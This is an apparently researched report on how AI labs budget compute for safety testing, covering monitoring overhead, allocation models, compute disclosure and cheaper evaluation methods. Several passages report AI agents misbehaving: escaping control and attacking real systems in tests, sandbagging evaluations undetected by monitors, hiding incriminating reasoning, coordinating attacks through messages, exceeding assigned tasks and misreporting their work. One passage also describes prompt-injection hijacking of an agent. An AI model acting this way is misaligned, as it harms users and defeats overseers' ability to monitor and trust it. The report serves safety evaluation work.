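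A lab that needs more compute for testing could rent it. An Epoch AI researcher estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Rented machines might be adequate for testing an ordinary model. For an unreleased model that can break into hardened networks, a lab would first have to make sure that the machines could contain the model and protect it from theft.

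In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't yet use all of its chips safely, so more chips of the same kind wouldn't have helped. Members of its technical staff said at a security conference that the company was slowing testing while it improved its security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). That same week, OpenAI announced that it had increased its testing of Astra's safeguards. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explained that a significant number of Astra and cyber workloads were still on hold until staff had moved them to better-isolated systems. Safety and alignment work was first in the queue.

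A lab can prepare for a launch by reserving chips months earlier in an environment that is already secure, but those chips may be used for less valuable work until the launch.

### What outsiders are allowed to use

A general compute shortage does not easily explain the cap on outside testers' connections. AISI's suite costs about $3,550 to run once at public prices. OpenAI's researchers each spend around $600 a day on AI tokens, and some spend more than $7,000, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One run of the suite therefore costs about as much as a typical researcher spends in six days, or a heavy user in half a day.

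Compute may limit testing for a few days if a new model is running on only a handful of machines. Secrecy and security are also reasons to limit access, regardless of chip supply. ETV Bharat reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's review by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up their own research.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the evaluation, they may see saved versions of a model, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. METR will carry out two assessments centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error. This access goes far beyond a capped connection to a nearly finished product. But evaluators still need a large token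 allowance to run a large test, so agreements like these should specify one.

### What 6% and 20% measure

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that labs publish how they divide their compute, and reported that about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) explains that this includes alignment research, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and evaluations, so testing received only part of the 6%.

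The percentage excludes the chips that serve customers. Training, research and internal use take at least 66% of Anthropic's compute spending, so safety work gets roughly 4% of the total. This figure understates safety work in one respect, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. For research by AI agents, the safety share was 12%. The data also cover only one week in July, so they can't show how much compute testing takes just before a launch, when it might take much more.

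If safety work's share had stayed at 6% throughout the first half of the year, safety work would have used about $356 million of the $5.93 billion or more that went to training, research and internal use. The $72 million campaign for one model would use a fifth of that $356 million at public prices, or about 3% of it at Anthropic's own costs.

A lab may give safety a small share of its compute without neglecting it. Anthropic points out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a large model, and a safety team may run short of people before it runs short of chips. The number of tests that the company's staff asked for and didn't get would be more useful to know.

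OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% "of the inference compute being monitored", not 20% of the company's total compute. Inference is the computation a model does when it generates text, including during tests and much of reinforcement learning. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it also requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools for any other purpose.

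Suppose the monitored runs use 30 of every 100 units of a company's compute. At 20% overhead, monitoring them would add 6 units, or 6% of the total. But the test runs themselves would need the full 20% more compute, so with a fixed number of chips, testers could do only 100/120 as many, or one-sixth fewer. The $72 million campaign would cost $86.4 million. OpenAI adds that the overhead varies a lot between workloads, so it might be higher or lower for a long cyber test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reports that the company won't bill customers for the overhead.

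Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that in 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured to date to the alignment of superintelligence over four years. Because the pledge was based on compute already secured, it becomes a smaller share of the total as the company acquires more. If a company's compute doubles every year, 20% of its current stock will be 1.25% of what it has four years later.

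OpenAI dissolved the team doing this work in May 2024. Jan Leike, who had co-led it, wrote as he left that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly rejected its requests for chips. This is the best-known case of safety researchers lacking compute at a well-funded lab. It concerned long-term research more than pre-release testing, but it shows that a promised share of compute gives little assurance if nobody outside the lab can check it.

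### Capacity or priority?

For most tests, then, a large lab is limited by how it chooses to use its chips. OpenAI's behaviour in August supports this. Before the Hugging Face attack, it had concentrated its monitoring on the runs it considered most dangerous and hadn't covered every run that involved tools. Within weeks of the attack, it accepted a 20% overhead to monitor a much wider set of runs. It also stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold while it did smaller tests. It could have done some of this earlier, since the main thing that had changed was its view of the danger.

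OpenAI instead attributes the delays to substantial engineering work, done at "great cost" to meet the new security standards, and doesn't blame a general shortage of chips. That explanation is believable, and it means that a lab can't simply move chips from training to testing, because testing also needs secure systems, people and well-built tasks.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it knowingly developed and tested advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he calls the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". The complaint cites more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. IBTimes UK's *California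 Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that OpenAI had reported these occasions to the state itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI replied that the state appears to be singling it out over a problem that every major lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It also pointed to the reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. Incidents at other labs support OpenAI's claim that the problem is shared, but each company may still have been able to prevent it.

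California's complaint, as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, alleges a failure to "adequately secure and monitor" tests, so it is weak evidence on whether OpenAI ran too few of them. If the state wins, the fine of $2,500 per violation may matter less than the court order it seeks to change how OpenAI works and the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct. Those two remedies could make thin safeguards cost OpenAI more than they save in chips.

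Competition is much of the reason a rich lab would hesitate to spend compute on safety testing. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing as playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also notes the company's claim that it will lose to rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to build better AI. Companies write prospectuses for investors, so the filing may not be a good guide to what staff do. Still, if managers believe that claim, they will value an hour of research compute above its price, and testing has to compete with research for that compute.

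Published research is a poorer guide to how much compute safety testing gets, because it doesn't show how many chips the testers got. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* finds that safety makes up a steadily falling share of Anthropic's public research output, but the author acknowledges that the capability teams may simply have started publishing more.

### Developers with few chips

DeepSeek, the Chinese developer of cheap open models, is short of compute. In comments to investors that leaked in July 2026, its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model, but that Huawei could supply only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* adds that OpenAI planned to use about eight times DeepSeek's total effective compute just to run its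 automated research "intern".

But Liang was talking about training. Suppose DeepSeek set aside 1% of those 16,000 chips, or 160, for a month of tests. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that chip time would be worth about $230,000, enough to pay for the $42,600 cyber campaign five times. At the same rate, the $72 million campaign would occupy all 16,000 chips for 94 days. A company testing its own cheap model would need less time. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost about a twentieth as much per task as Claude Opus 4.7. If the same ratio held for long runs, the campaign would take less than five days.

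A small developer that is short of chips should still test what its agents can do. The shortage makes it harder to spare chips for testing, though, and may rule out searching for very rare failures.

Publications from such companies suggest that they test their models, but mostly in short exchanges. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model, which appeared in Nature in September 2025, included safety benchmarks and jailbreak tests. Moonshot's technical report on Kimi K2, from July 2025, described attacks with automatically generated prompts. Both publications are more than a year old, and neither describes testing comparable to days of work on a cyber range. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer piece, thinks Chinese companies have much worse safety practices than American ones, but he gives no argument for this.

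Law may explain part of the difference. China's 2023 rules for generative AI require many public services to undergo a security assessment, much of which concerns the model's output. In the European Union, where the French developer Mistral is based, the AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, the act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10^25 calculations. In America, the proposed Frontier Act would also put the heaviest duties on the largest developers. Under rules like these, a company with fewer chips may have to run fewer tests, even if its model is good at hacking.

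Policy matters more than compute supply, especially the choice to release a model's weights, the numbers that make it work. A company can't withdraw a model that anyone has been able to download, so a test before release is its last chance to act on a bad result. Releasing the weights also lets outsiders test the model as much as they like, without anyone's permission. British and American government testers have assessed Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example. But tests that depend on the weights being public come too late to inform the decision to release them.

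### Taking chips from customers or from research

If a lab wants more compute for safety, someone has to give it up. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has built a mathematical model of who that should be. A lab divides its compute between capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i):

x + s + i = 1

The model covers a "takeoff period" of 18 months, in which AI goes from automating coding to outdoing the top human experts. In the starting case, research gets 50% of compute, safety 5% and customers 45%. Total compute doubles every six months. The risk is that people permanently lose control of AI. Part of this risk builds up each month that a capable AI is in use, and part comes with each increase in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later risk.

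More compute brings diminishing returns everywhere. Research speed rises with the square root of the compute it gets, so halving the research share slows research to about 71% of its former pace. That delays the end of the takeoff period by 4.1 months. For safety:

speed of learning = ½ + ½ × √(s / 5%)

The lab learns the first half anyway, for instance by watching its released models, so doubling the share of compute spent on safety from 5% to 10% makes learning only about a fifth faster.

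If a lab takes compute for testing from its customers, they get worse service now, but every new capability still arrives on time. Taking it from research slows progress, which gives safety knowledge longer to grow before each new level of capability. However, people are then exposed to the danger at each level for longer, and customers wait longer for better models.

Customers also wait longer for the chips that research will no longer need once the period ends. Gan finds that the best source of safety compute depends on how many of those chips customers can use. If they can use enough to end up with more than 63.5% of all compute, delay causes a large loss, and the lab loses less by taking the safety compute from customers alone. If they end up with less, the lab should take some of it from research too.

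In the main example, Gan allows customer service to fall 11.5% below what it would have been during the takeoff period. Because compute has diminishing returns, this frees almost 10 of the 45 percentage points of compute used for customers and raises safety's share from 5% to nearly 15%. Learning becomes about 36% faster. If the lab also uses more of its safety compute early, when the knowledge can protect against more of the later risk, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls to 14%. Allowing cuts to research as well improves the main result by less than one percentage point.

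The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan says these figures are not estimates of the real danger. The finding about which activity should give up compute is more useful, but it depends on how compute is divided at the start. It reverses if research takes more than 64% of compute, because research then has so much that a cut barely slows it. Gan notes that Anthropic spends at least 73% of its compute budget on things other than serving paying customers, which would put it above that threshold.

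That is uncertain because the 73% includes free access to Claude. Without it, the figure is at least 66%. Removing the 6% of research compute that goes to safety lowers that minimum to about 62%, just below the line, so the true figure could be on either side.

The model has other limits. It includes only one lab, and a regulator who can see and enforce how that lab uses its chips. It represents competition from rivals only as a deadline. It assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date and that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. It also covers safety research rather than testing, and a test improves safety only once someone acts on the result.

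Gan's square-root rule can estimate how much research progress a lab would lose by moving compute to testing. Suppose a lab moved 7% of its total compute from research to testing for three weeks to run the $72 million campaign. Research's share would fall from 50% to 43%, which would slow research by about 7%, so the lab would lose about a day and a half of progress. Delaying a release by three weeks to wait for the results would usually hurt the lab much more.

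### Publishing how the chips are used

A promise to give testing more compute means little unless outsiders can check it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes ways to measure how far AI is automating its own development and whether this speeds up capabilities more than safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes in much more detail how a company could account for its chips. This accounting is meant mainly to verify an agreed slowdown, but the same records could show how much compute goes to safety.

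The procedure has four steps:

1. The company logs every job that uses its chips, with the hours, the type of chip, the person or account responsible and, where relevant, the model and data. If an agent started the job, the log identifies the agent.
2. Staff and AI classifiers sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that don't. A job that helps both safety and capabilities counts as capabilities. The company also estimates how many chips stood idle.
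3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its likely errors and descriptions of some 30 non-capability projects chosen at random.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

In one made-up example, a lab uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 21% to serve customers, including 2% for customers whose conversations go back into training. Another 7% sits idle, 4% runs filters against misuse, and the remaining 4% goes to research that doesn't improve capabilities.

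Dean and Larsen say the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would then have a strong reason to cheat. A company could label capabilities research as safety work or run it on chips it doesn't report. They think stricter auditing could keep the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's compute, the error may be small enough to check whether capabilities research has fallen from 64% to 20%, but it would be too large to check whether safety research has risen from 4% to 6%.

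Tests are also hard to classify. From a test of whether an agent can break into a network, the safety team may learn that the model is dangerous and the training team may learn how to improve it. Under the strict rule, such a test could count as capabilities research, so a company that tested more might appear to care less about safety. To learn anything about testing, readers would need the compute used for it reported on a separate line, preferably for each model and with outside testers' use shown separately.

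Chip-hours are an imperfect measure of testing. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a METR researcher who, writing in a personal capacity, points out that much of the recent acceleration in AI research seems to come from using compute more efficiently. The same could happen in testing. A team that found a better way to provoke rare failures would learn more with fewer chips, but a disclosure of chip-hours would make this look like a cut in testing.

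## Which methods let a company learn more from fewer tests?

Most test plans give every task the same number of runs, however clear the results already are. If an agent has solved a task nine times out of nine, a tenth run adds almost no information, but many more runs would help for a task it has solved in two of five tries. Testers can save compute by moving runs to tasks with uncertain results, stopping long runs sooner, or testing only part of a run, though each shortcut can make them miss something they wanted to find.

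### Stopping when an estimate is good enough

AISI's free tool optstop decides during a test whether more runs are worth doing. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, describes the procedure:

1. The tester puts the tasks in random order and chooses how precise the result has to be, for example within 2.5 percentage points either way.
2. As results come in, optstop calculates a credible interval, the range that contains the agent's true success rate with 97% probability if the statistical model is right.
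3. It stops when the interval is narrow enough. For the precision in this example, the upper end minus the lower end must be less than 0.05.
4. It also stops if new results have almost ceased to narrow the interval. Otherwise, all the planned runs go ahead.

The tool applies these rules both to repeats of one task and to the whole set, so it can stop repeating an easy task early and continue with the others.

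Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings with about 2,000 planned trials each. He ran every trial and recorded where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores would have changed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most.

These trials were exam questions and writing exercises, not long agent runs. Optstop saved 93 to 97% of the trials with continuous scores, but only 59 to 84% with pass/fail scores, because a pass or fail carries less information. The pass/fail settings still needed roughly 320 to 820 trials, and AISI's whole cyber suite has only 355 runs, so at the same precision optstop might save little or nothing on that suite.

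A tester who accepts an interval twice as wide needs about a quarter as many trials. If agents' results vary about as much as Pilditch's did, that would be 80 to 205 runs, saving roughly 40 to 75% on the cyber suite. With the connection capped at 2 million tokens a minute, the suite would take one and a half to three and a half days instead of six. AISI's *Optimal stopping* says that smaller tests leave less to save, but that cutting even a few long, expensive runs is worthwhile.

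Stopping early is most dangerous when an agent hardly ever succeeds. A string of failures produces a narrow interval near zero, even if the agent would have broken into the network on the next run. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the limit. In the example, the actual width must then fall below one percentage point, which takes about 350 failures in a row by the same reasoning as the rule of three. An agent that succeeds once in 1,000 tries on average would still have a 70% chance of failing all 350.

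The main experiment didn't test this precaution, since its lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch checked the precaution separately, but the pass/fail model that combines the tasks never estimates a task's success rate at below about 0.25%, so it can't show that success is rarer than about one in 400 tries.

The extra caution in optstop also applies only to low scores. If a behaviour test counts good behaviour as a pass, an agent that deletes files once in 200 runs scores 99.5%, and optstop treats it as an easy case. Testers who use optstop for behaviour tests should therefore count misbehaviour as the "success".

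A narrow interval can also miss the true value. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. Before letting the tool stop a test, testers can check it on a finished evaluation or have it record its decisions while the full test continues.

Simpler stopping rules are riskier. AISI's *Early Stopping*, part of the documentation for its testing software, suggests skipping a task's remaining repeats once several results agree. If a tester stops when the first three attempts fail, an agent that can solve the task one time in five has about a 50% chance of appearing unable to solve it.

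Some decisions don't require a precise score. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) criticises fixed-size benchmarks as inefficient because testers have different aims, such as ranking models or choosing one. Suppose a company's threshold for acting is a 50% success rate on some task. If the true rate were 50%, the chance of nine or more successes in the first ten runs would be only about 1%, so after such a result the company could act without finding out whether the rate is 80% or 95%. It would have to set its stopping rule in advance, because checking after every run makes it more likely that a lucky streak will mislead it.

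Testers can also give each model only the tasks that are most informative for it. Pilditch cites one such method that cut the number of tasks by up to 90%. The method needs a bank of tasks whose difficulty is already known, which a new safety test usually lacks.

### Extending the curve from cheap runs

To project an agent's results, testers measure its success at several small token budgets, fit a curve and extend it to a budget they haven't tried. In the invented example below, an agent attempts 100 tasks five times each, with a limit of 4 million tokens per run. One of the tasks is to break into a particular network.

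| Token budget per run | Average success on all 100 tasks | Success on the break-in task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20% | 0% |
| 2 million | 26% | 0% |
| 4 million | 32% | 0% |
| 64 million, projected | 56% | 0% |
| 64 million, if actually tested | 56% | 40% |

Each doubling adds six points to the average, so the fitted line is:

success = 20% + 6 points × log₂(budget / 1 million)

Going from 1 million to 64 million tokens takes six doublings, which gives the projected 56%. The smaller runs use at most a sixteenth of the full test's token limit.

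But suppose the agent can solve the break-in task only with at least 10 million tokens. Its runs with fewer tokens all fail, so a line through those three zero scores stays at zero. In this example, the projection for the whole set is exactly right about how much the average will rise, but the company still misses the result it most needs because the curve doesn't predict which tasks the agent will begin to solve.

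AISI's budget studies found that late successes like this are common in cyber tests. The average may also depart from the projected line. The projection will be too high if the agent reaches a real limit, as on medical questions. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that the curve can also flatten for reasons unrelated to ability, such as limits on turns or time, or poor handling of the agent's memory.

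Testers can get results for all three budgets from one set of runs by noting when each success occurs. But METR points out in a July 2026 note that an agent may work differently if it knows its budget, just as a person plans differently for a day's work than for a week's. Counting only the successes in the first 1 million tokens of a 4-million-token run may therefore give a different result from a run with a limit of 1 million. Testers can also easily see when an agent finds a hidden string, but scoring a half-finished research project at every stage could cost as much as the projection saves.

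Brown's proposal to plot performance against compute would give others the data to make or check such projections. In *Safety Evals Should Project Test-Time Compute*, Cerruti wants companies to project the risk as well. An attacker with a large budget can try many versions of a prompt or use another model to improve them, and may find this worthwhile if the reward is high enough. Cerruti therefore proposes stating the conditions under which each safety claim applies. For example, a claim might read "no break-in in 355 runs of 50 million tokens each, with one harness and no human help", so readers could see that it doesn't cover an attacker with ten times the budget.

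AISI is still developing ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones, and lists whether this is possible as an open question. It is also looking for what it calls "minimum informative budgets", by raising the token limit until the hardest task the agent can solve stops getting harder. For safety tests, this is a better rule than waiting for the average score to level off, because one very hard task can matter more than twenty easy ones. But to confirm that a budget is enough, testers have to exceed it at least once. Even then, they can't tell whether the agent has reached its limit or would solve a harder task with more tokens, unless they raise the budget far enough to see it do so.

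A company can't safely assume that one model's token budget or gain per token will hold for the next. The latest models AISI tested reached higher scores with more than 100 million tokens, twice the limit in its earlier work. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, the largest useful budget has grown over time, while the gain per token shows no consistent trend. Old results on individual tasks are also an unreliable guide to a new model's performance, since AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

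### Finding the budget with the cheapest successes

Irregular's cost per success, the total spent divided by the number of successes, can help testers decide when to end a run that is going nowhere. METR gives the equivalent for a single task:

expected cost of one success = cost per attempt / chance of success per attempt

Testers can calculate this at several budgets from the same runs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a tester makes 100 attempts at a set of hard tasks with a limit of $40 each:

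| Limit per run | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $390 | 7 | $56 |
| $10 | $900 | 25 | $36 |
| $40 | $2,950 | 35 | $84 |

Of these limits, $10 gives the lowest cost per success. A tester who uses it for the next 100 attempts spends $900 instead of $2,950, but misses the ten successes that took more than $10. If all ten were on one task that the agent never solves within the limit, the cheaper test will make it seem that the agent can't do that task.

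The measure is also least reliable where successes are rare. Two successes in 20 runs could easily have been one or three, which would double the cost per success or cut it by a third. With no successes, the cost per success can't be calculated. The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but if an agent fails because it lacks a necessary skill, the next ten attempts will probably fail for the same reason.

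The lowest point is therefore a good limit for routine runs but a poor one for the whole test. A sensible compromise is to run every task at a modest limit and then rerun the unsolved ones at a much higher limit. For example, a limit of 10 million tokens would cut the maximum token use of AISI's 355 runs from 17.75 billion to 3.55 billion. If 20 tasks were still unsolved, giving each one five runs of up to 50 million tokens would add at most 5 billion, for a total of 8.55 billion, less than half the original maximum. The tester would still underestimate how reliably the agent can solve the other 51 tasks, but would have tried every unsolved task at the full 50 million tokens.

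### Testing part of a run

A failed run can be informative if testers score its progress, as they do in The Last Ones. An agent that completes 25 of the 32 steps then scores far higher than one that gets stuck after two, whereas both would get zero under pass/fail scoring. Detailed scores might also let optstop end testing sooner, as continuous scores did in Pilditch's experiment.

But partial progress is a poor guide to whether an agent can finish a task. *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li et al., 2026) cites two benchmarks of long computer tasks. On one, the best agent earned 77.7% of the available partial credit but completed only 44.3% of the tasks. On the other, the figures were 59.3% and 34.2%. Milestones also depend on the tester knowing the route. An agent that finds a shortcut, like the one the misconfigured router opened in Zero Energy, may miss many milestones and still reach the target.

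Another way to use part of a run is to replay a recorded beginning and test only what follows. Hu and colleagues did this to find out whether agents that operate a desktop computer can recover from their own mistakes:

1. They ran six agents on long office tasks that involved programs such as email, calendars and online shops, and collected 619 failed runs.
2. Software compared each failed run with the correct values to find the mistake that caused the failure. Experts repaired any unrelated earlier mistakes, and people checked the results.
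3. The researchers restored the computer to its original state and replayed the recorded actions, stopping 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the mistake. They kept a replay only if it reproduced the recorded state.
4. An agent took over with the task and the history in front of it, but no warning that anything was wrong. It could take up to 100 more steps.

The study drew 2,250 starting points from 100 tasks. When agents took over their own failed runs, none completed more than 25.5% of the tasks from any of the six stopping points, even with three tries each. The agents recognised the mistake at most 44% of the time, and often failed to repair the damage after noticing it. An ordinary test would have shown only that the agents had failed.

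Hu and colleagues estimate that each takeover cost about $1.40 for the three commercial models, since replaying recorded actions needs no calls to the model. But they based this estimate on the cost of full runs of the simpler tasks they used to build the long ones, so it doesn't show how much replay saved. They also estimate that Claude Opus 4.8 needed about 70 minutes for each takeover, compared with 38 minutes for a full run of a simpler task.

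Grading cost more than the runs. The three commercial models did 383 takeovers for an estimated $533 in total. Having another AI model judge them cost around $2,160, or about $120 for each combination of model and stopping point. The people who labelled the mistakes and checked the replays added to the cost. Replay may therefore save little when a tester has to build and grade many different starting points.

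It can save much more when the interesting moment is rare. Suppose an agent comes across an administrator's password in one run in 20, and the tester wants to know whether it misuses the password:

overall rate = chance of finding the password × chance of misusing it once found

If 300 replays that start after the agent has the password show no misuse, the rule of three puts the misuse rate from that point below 1%, with about 95% confidence. If the agent gets the password in one in 20 complete runs, the overall misuse rate is below 1 in 2,000. Showing that directly would take about 6,000 complete runs without misuse. Anthropic used a similar approach when it restarted Mythos 5 from different points in the record of a real attack.

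The calculation assumes that the tester knows how often agents find the password and has recorded a fair sample of the ways they find it. Three hundred replays of one recording would mostly show how the agent reacts to that one history. An agent might also behave differently if another model produced the history.

The computer also has to return to the same state each time, so Hu and colleagues switched off automatic updates and notifications. A replay is much harder on a network where logins expire or a security team reacts, and on the live internet it could repeat real damage.

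### Common abilities and rare behaviour

The evidence mostly suggests that these methods save the most when a tester measures something an agent does fairly often. Pilditch's large savings came at success rates between about 5% and 83%, and his tool is designed to require more data when the rate is below 1%. Projection and cost per success both work poorly when the cheap runs contain no successes.

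Shorter tests can also miss behaviour that nobody planned to measure. In six of Anthropic's roughly 141,000 cyber test runs, models attacked real systems. If the company had randomly dropped 81% of the runs, the average saving in Pilditch's experiment, it would have had about a 28% chance of dropping all six. Dropping them would have prevented those attacks, but Anthropic wouldn't have learned from these tests that its models could attack real systems.

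Replay is the main evidence on the other side, since it can make a rare situation as easy to study as a common one. But someone must first have seen or imagined the situation. It would have been hard to prepare a replay of agents leaving one another messages through a software installation service before any agent had done so.

A company can also put the compute it saves on testing common abilities toward a wider search, as Pilditch recommends, but the savings are too small to rule out rare misbehaviour. Halving the cost of the $42,600 cyber campaign would save $21,300, enough for 2,130 more runs at $10 each. If none of those runs showed misbehaviour, they would rule out a rate above about 1 in 700. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 runs, so most of the savings would be better spent on varied, full-length runs that might reveal a new kind of failure, which testers could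 then study by replay.

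## What can a company do when testing is not finished?

Even with cheaper methods, a company may reach its planned release date with long test runs unfinished or with results that nobody can explain yet. It can wait, release the agent to a few customers, release it with some abilities blocked, or release it to everyone and monitor what happens. Each choice depends on a different guess about what the tests haven't covered.

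### What each choice assumes

A company that delays an agent's release assumes that more testing will find something it can act on. It also assumes that the agent will do no harm in the meantime, but staff may keep using it while customers wait.

Releasing an agent to a few trusted customers makes sense if the main danger is misuse. A vetted bank is unlikely to ask for a break-in tool, but vetting the bank doesn't stop an agent that sometimes deletes backups from deleting the bank's. A small release still limits the number of accidents. Suppose 100 trusted customers each start 100 runs a day, and the agent misbehaves once in 10,000 runs. They would see about one incident a day, compared with 100 in a wider release with a million daily runs. The trusted customers would also produce 300,000 runs in a month. If someone checked them all and found no misbehaviour, the rule of three would put the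 rate below about 1 in 100,000. Getting that result in a laboratory would cost millions of dollars.

Blocking abilities works only if the company knows which ones are dangerous and the blocks hold. If testers never looked for a dangerous ability in another field, a cyber filter won't block it.

A company that releases an agent before testing is finished and monitors its use is relying on noticing trouble in time to stop it. If its monitoring stops nine incidents in ten, an agent that would otherwise cause 100 a day still causes ten. A company that publishes its model's weights can't rely on this, because it can't monitor or stop the copies that other people run.

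The company also needs friendly testers to find a weakness before attackers do. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that this happened with ChatGPT Agent. CAISI attacked the product after its release and found two new security flaws. The flaws seemed useless at first, but when the testers combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent, about half of their attacks succeeded. An attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on other websites.

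### Four weeks with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI used all four approaches with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber ability. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and expanded its tests of the safeguards. It placed Astra at Critical on 1 September and began releasing it on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. The release may have been delayed by more or less than that, since Axios reported that the planned release date was unclear.

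OpenAI withheld Astra's most advanced cyber functions from ordinary customers. It opened them first to a small group of testers and planned to extend them, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to people who defend networks. For everyone else, a monitor checks the agent's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. ChatGPT users may then have to review the action before the agent continues, while for customers who connect their own software, the task ends. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security.

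The extra weeks settled whether Astra could attack hardened software. It produced working attacks, and later failures would not change that. It is harder to tell whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's evidence is mostly that Astra behaves better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers already had. The table gives some results from OpenAI's system card; lower figures are better. Some of these tests may predate August.

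| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a warning or access barrier | 64% | 19% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office work, under the default rules for asking permission | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Followed improper instructions on a planted message board | 52% | 0% |
| Obeyed an attacker's hidden instruction at least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% |

OpenAI made these situations difficult on purpose, so customers should see far lower rates. It also had Astra redo more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and found about half as many serious warning signs as with Sol. This is good evidence that a typical Astra run is less likely to go wrong, but weaker evidence that the total risk fell, because a more capable agent can do more damage when it goes wrong and customers may trust it with more.

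OpenAI released Astra with some questions still open. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to do badly on an evaluation, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI notes that these findings come mostly from tests in which the model was told to evade detection. But they are a reason to trust the monitoring less, and OpenAI was counting on it to cover the gaps in its other tests.

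OpenAI had also noticed its agents communicating with other agents that the same user had started in the same harness, but none of its published measurements covered this. The gap was significant because agents had organised an attack through messages in July. The public learned about Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks only in late September, more than three weeks after the release began. AISI ran that test on a pre-release version, so OpenAI may have known about the attacks earlier.

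### The model OpenAI held back

In late September OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It sometimes gave a false account of what it had done, and it went beyond its assigned task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

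The same training may have caused both the progress and the problem. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at finishing a job. But Jain said it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles while staying within its limits, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*. OpenAI is investigating the cause and hopes to build later models on the same base.

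Cancelling was a reasonable response to an agent that oversteps its instructions and misreports its work. The main worry with GPT-6 Astra was that attackers would use it, so OpenAI could restrict who got the dangerous functions. This fault affects every customer, and there is no single ability to block. A user who reads a false report may not realise that anything needs checking. OpenAI also had less to lose by cancelling than it would have had in August, because it was already selling GPT-6 Astra.

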